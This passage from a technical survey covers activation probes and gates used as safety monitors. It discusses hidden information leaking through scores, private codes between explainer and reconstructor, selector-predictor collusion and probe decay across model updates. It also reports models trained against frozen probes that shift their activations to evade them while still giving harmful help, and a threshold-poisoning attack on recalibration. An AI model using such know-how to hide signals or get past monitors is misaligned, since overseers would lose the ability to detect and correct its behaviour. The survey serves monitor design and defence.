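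Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduce the effect to four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half. A linear concept predictor with weights (0, 1) and no constant separates the halves perfectly, and gives the cluster centres these scores:

| Cluster centre | Concept | Answer | Score |
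|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Each half contains one cluster with answer 0 and one with answer 1, so the concept doesn't help predict the answer. But the exact score identifies the cluster and therefore the answer. In the experiment, a classifier using the exact scores reached 85.6% accuracy, and one using the same scores rounded to 0 or 1 reached 49.5%.

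### What joint training adds

In sequential training, the second network can use any information the scores already contain, but it can't cause them to contain more. Joint training removes that limit because the gradient of the answer loss reaches the concept predictor and trains it to add information to the scores that lowers that loss.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured hidden information using three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were true. Their jointly trained model had outputs for only two of the concepts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. The highest possible AUROC from the true values of the two concepts is therefore 0.875, which a network trained on those values reached. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs also predicted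 the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5, even though the concepts were independent.

Raising λ works less well against a leak than it did against the gate that opened on the wrong inputs, because the hidden signal can shrink. Suppose a gate scores every harmful prompt at 0.99, and lowering half of those scores to 0.98 would give the next component a yes-or-no answer that it would otherwise have to guess at even odds. The average label loss on those prompts rises by about 0.005, while the task loss can fall by up to 0.69. The signal can therefore lower the total loss at any λ below about 136. With scores of 0.999 and 0.998, that limit is about ten times higher. If the next component receives logits, as in the models of Koh and colleagues, the smaller signal is just as easy to detect, since the two logits differ by about 0.7 in both cases. Real training may not produce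 such a signal, but a large λ doesn't rule it out.

### The cost of hard thresholds

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on removes the variation that carries hidden information. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the odd-or-even test, accuracy fell from 67.3% with raw scores to 50.5% with rounded ones.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, the points with answer 0 lie where the two concept classes overlap, so an uncertain concept prediction is evidence for answer 0. Accuracy there dropped from 99.7% with raw scores to 51.9% with rounded ones. They recovered most of the loss by running the concept predictor many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the votes. This gave 95.2% on the overlapping data and still only 50.2% on odd or even. The rounding has to come before the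 averaging, because averaging the raw scores instead gave 64.9% on odd or even, almost as much leakage as before.

Rounding is also less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random concepts, each rounded to 0 or 1, carried more information about the digit images than one might expect. A single on-off gate can transmit only its flag, but a system with a gate in each of 30 layers could transmit a pattern of 30 flags.

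Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but make it visible. They first build a decision tree that uses only the true yes-or-no concepts. Where the tree can't separate the examples any further, they let it split on the raw scores. Each split on raw scores marks a group of examples for which the model relies on leaked information, and the drop in entropy at that split estimates how much.

### A defence of leakage

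Most researchers who work on concept models treat leakage as a defect. If a concept's score also carries hidden information, correcting the score by hand may erase that information and change the answer unpredictably. Someone reading the scores also can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary for accuracy, because lists of concepts are almost never complete. For example, a model restricted to a list of animal attributes that omits scales can't identify reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the representation supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and keeps the information about each concept in an identifiable part that a person can overwrite. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the model's answer when every concept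 is set to its true value.

The main test used the bird data with 22 of the 112 attributes. The leaky model had 22 concept outputs and 500 unlabeled activations. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leaks, though the two had nearly the same concept AUROC (0.937 and 0.939). They also used the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched between the two models, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

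Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing, and accepts the concern that leaks may help a model exploit spurious shortcuts. The case for allowing leaks is still persuasive for a classifier whose purpose is accuracy. It is much weaker for a monitor with a single score, because the score has no separate part to hold the extra information. The bird model carried that information in 500 separate activations. If a component needs more information about a prompt than whether it is harmful, it should likewise get the rest through a second input instead of through the score.

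A second input isn't enough by itself. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a third, unlabelled output to their jointly trained model to hold the missing concept. The new output didn't capture that concept consistently from run to run, and the labelled outputs still leaked information. Their model lacked Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which may explain the different result.

### Private codes between an explainer and its reconstructor

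Text can carry hidden information too, even though a person can check whether its statements are true. In the natural-language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a verbalizer describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but not for true statements.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested such pairs on small language models trained on artificial stories. One type of story has five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer describes an activation taken between the object and the activity, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

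Dingeto tested which words the reconstructor relied on by changing one claim at a time and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set amount, such as 0.05. One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror, and the description scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, so the reconstructor depended on both words even though they were false. Changing "Mia", which was true, made almost no difference. The description also gave a false activity, "paint". Changing it lowered the score by 0.14, although the activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity.

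Dingeto calls such wording a private code, without implying intent. Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three on these stories and two on stories about a marketplace. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

The decisive test replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's descriptions. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The true claims stayed grounded, so the drop did not happen because the new reconstructor was worse overall. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently phrased descriptions. The false words therefore had a meaning that only the original pair shared.

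These codes developed without any gradient passing through the text. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions, and training reinforced those that the reconstructor could use best. Converting a score into discrete symbols therefore does not prevent such codes if there are enough symbols and selection favours the useful ones. The codes disappeared when Dingeto used RECAP, a method that trains the underlying model to keep chosen facts readable.

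There is less evidence for codes in larger systems. Dingeto found a different problem in a publicly released verbalizer for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but Dingeto could confirm that only about 2% of their specific claims were grounded. This is a lower bound because the test misses some grounded claims. Paraphrasing a description only lowered the score to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. Paraphrasing would have broken a code based on particular words, so the score mostly reflected the general topic.

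### Selectors and predictors that collude

A similar failure affects methods that explain a prediction by pointing to part of the input. A selector picks out the part that supposedly matters, and a predictor has to give the answer from that part alone. When the two train together, the selector's choice can encode the answer, which researchers call collusion or degeneration. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks a comma from every text in one class and a full stop from every text in the other. The predictor then gets every answer right from punctuation that is worthless as an explanation.

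Jointly trained parts can start passing hidden information by accident. *FR* (2022) describes a selector that, early in training, happens to pick a dash from negative reviews. The predictor overfits to the dash, and from then on the selector does best by picking more dashes.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, measured how much hidden information can pass this way using images of handwritten digits. One jointly trained method, L2X, was limited to showing its predictor a single pixel of each image, yet the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The selector, which sees the whole image, had in effect recognised the digit and signalled it through the position of the pixel. This code needs only ten of the image's 784 pixel positions, one for each digit.

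Jethani and colleagues then gave the selected pixels to an independent evaluator. They had trained it on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so it had learned to predict the digit from what the visible pixels show, not from which pixels the selector chose. They also built REAL-X, which trains its own predictor on random selections in the same way, and BASE-X, a jointly trained version for comparison.

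| Method | Predictor's training | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, which share an optimisation procedure and differ mainly in whether the predictor adapts to the selector. On chest x-rays, two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's selections well above those of the joint methods.

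The evaluator has to be independent, and training a new one doesn't guarantee that. Jethani and colleagues point out that an evaluator trained from scratch on the selector's own choices could learn the code hidden in those choices and score them well. Dingeto's replacement reconstructor was independent because it had no exposure to the descriptions under test.

### What this means for a continuous gate

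When a gate multiplies a component's output by a score, the size of the added vector reveals that score to every later layer. If later layers can distinguish steps of 0.01, an open gate with scores between 0.5 and 1 can transmit about 50 different values, or 5.6 bits, whereas an on-off gate transmits only the flag. *CLEAR* trains a gate of this kind jointly with its adapter, so training on its main loss could add information to the scores of unsafe prompts. Chua and colleagues freeze their gate, so the adapter can use the information already in the scores, like the second network in the digit experiment, but can't add to it.

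The simplest precaution is to pass on only the thresholded decision and keep the continuous score for logs and for setting the threshold. The drawback is that a borderline prompt then gets either the full intervention or none. Where an intermediate strength is important, averaging rounded votes, as Lockhart and colleagues do, should leak less information than passing on the raw score.

Random replacement values can also make the hidden signal useless. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) studied data in which one feature determines which of the others matter. Jointly trained methods that replace masked features with zero learned to use the zero as a signal, and two of them identified the deciding feature as important only about 51% and 58% of the time. Replacing masked features with random draws from the data raised this to 100% while keeping joint training. That method uses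 continuous masks, like a gate's score, but the mathematical guarantee against leakage covers only on-off masks, so the support for continuous masks is experimental.

For a gate, the equivalent would be to add random noise to the score before the component receives it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide the difference between 0.99 and 0.98. A usable signal would need a gap of about 0.2 to 0.3, which would increase the label loss far more. In the earlier example, a λ of about 4 would then be enough to outweigh the benefit, instead of 136. The drawback is that the intervention would vary a little at random from prompt to prompt.

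A developer can test for a leak by swapping the gate, much as Dingeto swapped the reconstructor. The replacement should learn only from the harmfulness labels, without seeing the first gate's scores or the main loss, and its average scores on harmful and on harmless prompts should be close to the original's. If it detects harm equally well but the main loss rises, later layers were probably using information in the original scores other than harmfulness. The developer can also check whether the original gate's score predicts, among harmful prompts only, how much the component helps. The digit experiment shows that even a separately trained gate's score may predict this to some extent, so the replacement gate serves as the baseline, and only a stronger link than that points to joint training.

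## Why a fixed monitor loses accuracy as the model changes

A frozen probe can fail even when nobody trains the model against it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on customer-service dialogues and keeps the old harmfulness probe. The training doesn't use the probe's score, but it still changes the activations the probe reads. How much accuracy the probe loses, and how easily the developer can recover it, depends on how those activations change.

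### Translation, rotation and loss

Suppose four prompts each have an activation made of two numbers. The harmful prompts have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the harmless ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and no constant term uses the first number as its logit, so a threshold of 0 separates the two groups perfectly.

Translation moves every activation by the same amount. It changes a linear probe's logits only if part of the shift lies along the probe's weights. For example, if the weights are (1, 0) and the threshold is 0, fine-tuning that adds (−3, 0) to every activation lowers every logit by 3. The logits keep their order, so moving the threshold to −3 restores the probe's original accuracy. Adding (0, −3) instead would leave every logit unchanged.

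Rotation is worse for the ranking. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the harmful prompts to (−1, 2) and (1, 2) and the harmless ones to (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The old probe gives each pair logits of −1 and 1, so no threshold can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second number now holds all the information needed to separate them. A linear map that turns the activations back restores the old probe's accuracy, and refitting gives a new probe with weights (0, 1).

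If training instead sets the first number to 0 for every prompt, each harmful prompt ends up with the same activations as a harmless one. Nothing computed from these activations alone can distinguish the two, though another layer might still contain the information.

| Change | AUROC of the old probe | New threshold | Linear map | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by (−3, 0) | 1.0 | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs |
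| Quarter turn | 0.5 | Fails | Repairs | Repairs |
| First number becomes 0 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Real updates mix all three, and the losses are usually partial. Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one gives a rough estimate of the mix, because refitting recovers whatever is still linearly readable.

### How far frozen probes decay

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of model update. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Testing six layers, with five probes for each, gave 2,520 comparisons.

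| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing numbers less precisely) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The loss of accuracy depended as much on the property being monitored as on the update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmfulness and only 8% for unsafe requests, even though some of the adapters trained refusal behaviour directly. Changing a behaviour therefore doesn't always break the probe for it. The AUROC figures also understate the loss at strict thresholds. For harmfulness, median AUROC loss was 0.024, but median detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

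When Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the drop was not due to lost information.

Reinforcement learning on code gave a less reassuring result. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B from such a run in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task. A probe reads the correct task from the activations at the end of the question. Over the run, the accuracy of a probe fitted beforehand fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of that loss, with accuracy ending at 79.2%.

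The rest of the drop could occur because the model lost the information or because a linear probe can no longer read it. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't distinguish between these explanations, and in another measurement on the same run they found no trend in refitted probes. The probe also tracks a fact stated in the prompt rather than a safety property, so the size of the drop may be different for a harmfulness monitor.

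bigsnarfdude (2026), in *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post, points to a much larger drop in the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. According to the post, ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, with no penalty from any detector, took the AUROC of deception probes outside that task from 0.991 to 0.376. That is below chance, so the ranking partly reversed, which could come from a rotation of more than a quarter turn or from a change in what the model treats as true, the "belief drift" of the post's subtitle. Either way, an experiment that trains a model against its own probe needs a comparison run without the probe in the loss. Otherwise it will count ordinary drift as evasion.

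The fastest decay occurred in the smallest models. In all three of Dingeto's runs, the accuracy of probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) restored their accuracy without labels in all nine cases tested. Only three of these cases appear to involve drift, since the other six paired models trained from different random starting points.

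Dingeto also restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that also stretched or skewed the activations, in 16 to 64 independent directions. Maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, so the drift in these models was much more complex than the quarter turn in the sketch.

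### Probes that transfer across pretraining

Some probes keep most of their accuracy through far more training than this. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a given problem, so that developers could track its abilities without running full benchmarks. Their best design is a small transformer that takes activations from every layer as input. A probe of this design fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining had an AUROC of 0.764 there and 0.751 at the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, another open model, a probe fitted at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, where a newly fitted one reached 0.786.

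The probe's design made a large difference. A version that used a LoRA adapter on the model itself fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same stretch of OLMo-3's training. Liu and colleagues explain that the adapter was tuned to weights that then changed, whereas the activations evolve more smoothly. The better probe may also have been stable because hard problems are hard for most checkpoints. A probe with enough capacity could judge difficulty largely from the content of the question. That ability would transfer well but wouldn't help a monitor detect deception. The result also doesn't show that linear probes transfer, since Liu and colleagues' linear baseline averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint where they fitted it.

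A further test by Liu and colleagues shows why AUROC isn't enough. They damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which cut its average success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe still ranked the problems about as well as before, with its AUROC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760. But its average prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, overestimating the model's success rate by 16 percentage points.

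### When the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

The same failure can make a guardrail miss more harmful prompts or flag more harmless ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones, and AUROC is 0.98. If an update lowers every score by 1, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold catches only 37% of harmful prompts. If the update instead raises every score by 1, the threshold catches 95% of harmful prompts but also flags 9% of harmless ones.

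In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured this loss of accuracy on 16 public model updates. For each update, they trained a linear harmfulness probe on the older model, using activations averaged over the prompt's tokens. They chose the layer where the probe worked best and set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, making 18 tests in all.

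The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. By Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, none of the 18 probes had gone stale. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
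| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference training | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

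In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a gate with that rate would intervene on about one harmless prompt in seven. (The ratios in the table are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates.) In all ten tests where false positives increased greatly, detection also rose, so the problem there was false alarms. The last row shows the more dangerous failure, because the guardrail missed most harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms than before. It is the only such case, and that release changed the model's configuration as well as its weights.

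Shifts in the average score explain only part of the change in the false-positive rate. If harmless scores keep the same average but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, a threshold of 2.33 flags 6% of them instead of 1%. Shire and Kim tested this on 63 combinations of update and layer. Adjusting for both the average and the spread of harmless scores reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, while adjusting for the average alone did so in 73%. In the 22 cases where the rate changed substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. These results fit the mechanism proposed in *Feature Drift* by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, in which a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution changes.

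The content of the fine-tuning data mattered too. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B with either general instructions or safety data. After the same number of steps, the error in the false-positive rate was more than five times as large with safety data. General training shifted the activations of harmless prompts almost at right angles to the probe's weights, which hardly affects the score, as in the sketch. Safety training moved them slightly toward the harmful side. The error was largest after just 25 steps. However, each adapter comes from a single training run.

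A fixed monitor seems to lose the most accuracy when a base model is turned into an assistant. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first set, which mostly covered that step. It changed by a factor of two or more in only three of the nine tests in their second set, which mostly covered later updates. They caution that the sets also differed in prompt format and in how they selected the updates. They also summarise two anonymous conference submissions with similar findings. *Fighting the Drift* tests unchanged probes on two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3 7B, after each of three training stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning), and finds that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appears after the supervised stage. *The Base Case* reports that updates to an already post-trained model move a threshold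 less than updates to a base model.

Shire and Kim found much smaller drops in AUROC than Duan did, even for LoRA updates, where their median change was about −0.009 compared with Duan's −0.037. They don't explain the difference. It may be partly due to the choice of layer, since Duan pooled six fixed layers while Shire and Kim's main results use the best one. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

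### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration keeps the probe and moves the threshold. It needs only stored harmless prompts. The developer runs them through the updated model and sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 such prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of their first set. The detection rate then depends on the updated model. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, it was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update.

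The same prompts can show whether a reset is necessary. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. The count gave a false alarm in 11% of the other cases.

Recalibration can't restore the monitor's ranking of prompts, so it fails after a large rotation or loss of information. It also requires prompts that are all harmless and come from the right population. *The Base Case* found that recalibrating on harmless prompts from a different population missed the target false-positive rate. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who slips in ten very high-scoring harmful prompts can push the threshold above every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's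 tests, the reset guardrail then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts is unreliable because the share of harmful prompts in live traffic can change. Shire and Kim adjusted the threshold after an update so that the same share of all traffic scored above it as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, detection fell to between 20% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts had pushed the threshold up.

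Harmless prompts also can't reveal a loss of detection confined to one kind of harm. Shire and Kim built updates that lowered the scores of a single harm category. For one of three categories, three of five attempts passed both the AUROC check and a check on harmless scores, but a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts exposed all three attempts.

### Realigning the activations

Realignment translates the new activations back into the old model's terms. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A and a vector c so that

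A·h′ + c ≈ h

where h′ is the updated model's activation and h is the original's. The old probe then scores A·h′ + c. Its logit is

w·(A·h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

which is just a linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw. Realignment therefore builds a new probe without labels, and with plenty of labelled data a refitted probe should do at least as well.

For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix A has 16.8 million numbers, far more than a few thousand prompts can determine reliably. Developers therefore restrict A, either by penalizing large entries (ridge regression) or by allowing only rotations and reflections (the Procrustes method). They also need the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

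In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the gains came from a real correspondence between the models. *Fighting the Drift* reports less uniform results. Realignment closed much of the gap, but the realigned probe was sometimes less accurate than a refitted probe, or even than the frozen one.

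A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim applied realignment to their 18 tests and nine LoRA runs and kept the old thresholds. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. The probes already ranked examples well in these cases, so realignment had little to improve, but a developer who realigns a probe should also reset its threshold.

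Developers who no longer have the old model can try a simpler correction. Many probes first standardise each activation entry by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Recomputing both on the updated model corrects shifts and changes of scale. In Shire and Kim's tests, this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target, but only if half the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's training set. On traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The average of such traffic is close to a typical harmless prompt, so subtracting it moves harmless prompts toward the middle of the scale, near the old boundary.

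### Refitting the probe

To refit a harmfulness probe, the developer can reuse the old labels because the prompts haven't changed, and only has to run the prompts again and fit the probe. Labels about the model's own conduct, such as whether an answer was deceptive or a solution correct, can go out of date as the model changes, and the developer then has to collect and label new answers. The refitted probe also needs a new threshold.

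Refitting a monitor can't recover information that training has removed. Dingeto caused such a loss by training a model to bring its activations closer to versions rebuilt from their text descriptions. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy at every strength of this training, but the model predicted text as well as before, so the usual training loss didn't reveal the problem. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Dingeto used RECAP to make chosen words readable in a 160-million-parameter model, then continued training on next-word prediction alone. The AUROC of newly fitted probes for those words fell from at least 0.98 to about 0.84 within 250 steps, and after 2,000 steps it was about 0.80, close to that of a model never trained with RECAP.

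## Training against fixed and refitted probes

Ordinary fine-tuning moves activations without regard to a probe's boundary, but if the probe's score is part of the loss, training pushes activations toward the side that the probe scores as harmless. The fullest test of such training is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen. They used probe scores as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest, and compared fixed probes with probes refitted after every training step. The models evaded the fixed probes within a few steps, while training against refitted probes changed what the models wrote.

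### One training step

The harmfulness experiments started from two open models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 never learned to refuse, and the researchers had removed refusal behaviour from their copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fitted the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public labelled dataset. They gave each token the label of its answer and fitted the probe to push the logit z above 1 on harmful tokens and below −1 on harmless ones.

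Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The current model writes answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe reads the activation of every answer token at layer 19 and computes z.
3. Each token adds the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z), so a token with z = 2 adds 3 and one at −1 or below adds nothing. A KL penalty, weighted by 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama, grows as the model's predictions on 16 ordinary, harmless exchanges move away from the original model's.
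4. The gradient of the total loss updates a LoRA adapter of rank 64 in every layer. The probe's weights don't change during this update.
5. The researchers refit the probe on the updated model, or leave it alone if it is a frozen one.

A harmfulness run consists of 50 such steps.

The hinge loss in step 3 is the probe's own fitting loss with every token labelled harmless, so on harmful content the probe and the model train toward opposite labels. The KL penalty doesn't interfere with this because it covers only harmless exchanges and doesn't penalize changes in answers to harmful prompts.

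The probe's gradient doesn't pass through the choice of words. Because the probe reads layer 19, its gradient reaches only the adapters up to that layer, and the adapters above it learn only from the KL penalty. The text changes only if the upper layers turn the altered activations into different words. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out that when the probe's score is used only as a reward, any evasion has to come through the text instead.

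### Three treatments of the probe

Besides the frozen probe, the study uses two kinds of refitted probe. For a continuously updated probe, the researchers run the same labelled answers through the current model after each training step and continue fitting the probe from its current weights. If it is a single linear probe, they do this for 2,000 small steps. For a retrained probe, they discard the weights and repeat the full initial fit of 5,000 steps.

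Refitting the probe after each of 50 steps means running all 1,500 labelled answers through the model each time. That is 75,000 answers in total, compared with the 800 that the model generates during the run. Processing an answer is much faster than generating one, but the extra compute would matter for a large model.

The researchers also tried more flexible detectors. One, a "polytope", has 16 boundaries drawn on non-linear features of the activation and flags a token if any of its 16 logits is positive. Refitting moves the boundaries but doesn't change the features.

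They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which uses a judge model to score, from 0 to 1, how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while the average score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of detector. The table gives scores on 40 other prompts. From each run, the researchers took the checkpoint that scored lowest on the 100 test prompts while keeping at least 95% of the original model's average on three general benchmarks.

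| Probe during training | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, polytope | Llama, linear probe | Llama, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The difference between frozen and refitted probes is far larger than any other difference in the table. The smaller differences are less reliable. When the researchers scored the same checkpoints on the same prompts for another experiment, Llama trained against the updated linear probe got 0.35 instead of 0.22, and Llama trained against the retrained polytope got 0.38 instead of 0.22. The models trained against frozen probes still scored between 0.53 and 0.67. So it is unclear whether updating a probe is better than retraining it from scratch, or whether a polytope is better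 than a single probe. The results do show that a more flexible boundary gives no protection if it stays fixed. Varying the number of boundaries in an updated polytope from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral.

Refitted probes also worked well with few labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the score to 0.15 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama with 750 pairs from the same dataset.

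### Why a shift defeats a fixed boundary

Of the four activations from the previous section, each harmful one has a logit of 2 and so a loss of 3, while each harmless one has a logit of −2 and no loss. Shifting all four by (−3, 0) lowers the logits to −1 and −5, which reduces the loss to zero without changing the distance between the two groups.

Gradient descent finds this solution quickly because the loss pushes every token above the margin equally along −w, so the pushes from thousands of tokens add up. Moving along −w is also the shortest way to lower a logit from z to −1, with a displacement of (z + 1)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The activations of these two models have 4,096 dimensions, and this move leaves the 4,095 orthogonal to w unchanged.

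A shift also takes very little change to the weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains that adding a constant vector to a layer's output is equivalent to adjusting that layer's constant term. Low-rank adapters seem to learn such shifts readily. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from its training data and half from an unrelated passage, and found that nearly all of them lay along a single line.

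The upper layers can then undo the shift. The KL penalty trains them to do this wherever the shift would change answers to harmless prompts. Because the shift is much the same for every prompt, the correction probably carries over to harmful ones. The model then writes what it wrote before, and only its activations at layer 19 have changed.

The measurements fit this account. Under the frozen linear probe, the average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers, until the harmful average was on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups stayed separable throughout. On Llama, the harmful answers crossed the boundary within the first five steps, so at this learning rate, refitting every ten steps would probably be too late.

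Moving the threshold once would repair the frozen probe as a monitor but not as a training signal, because the next few training steps could produce the same shift again. Resetting the threshold after every step might help, but none of the three regimes tests this, since each either leaves the probe unchanged or also refits its weights.

### What refitting rules out

In the example, refitting puts the boundary at −3, midway between the shifted groups, which sets the probe's constant to 3. The harmful logits return to 2, and the loss returns to its starting value.

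The same is true of any reversible linear change because, as with realignment, some linear probe on the new activations gives every token its old score. Translating, rotating or stretching the activations can lower the loss only until refitting finds that probe, which may take many steps. If training shrank the activations to a tenth of their size, for example, the probe would need weights ten times as large, and a short refit might not increase them enough.

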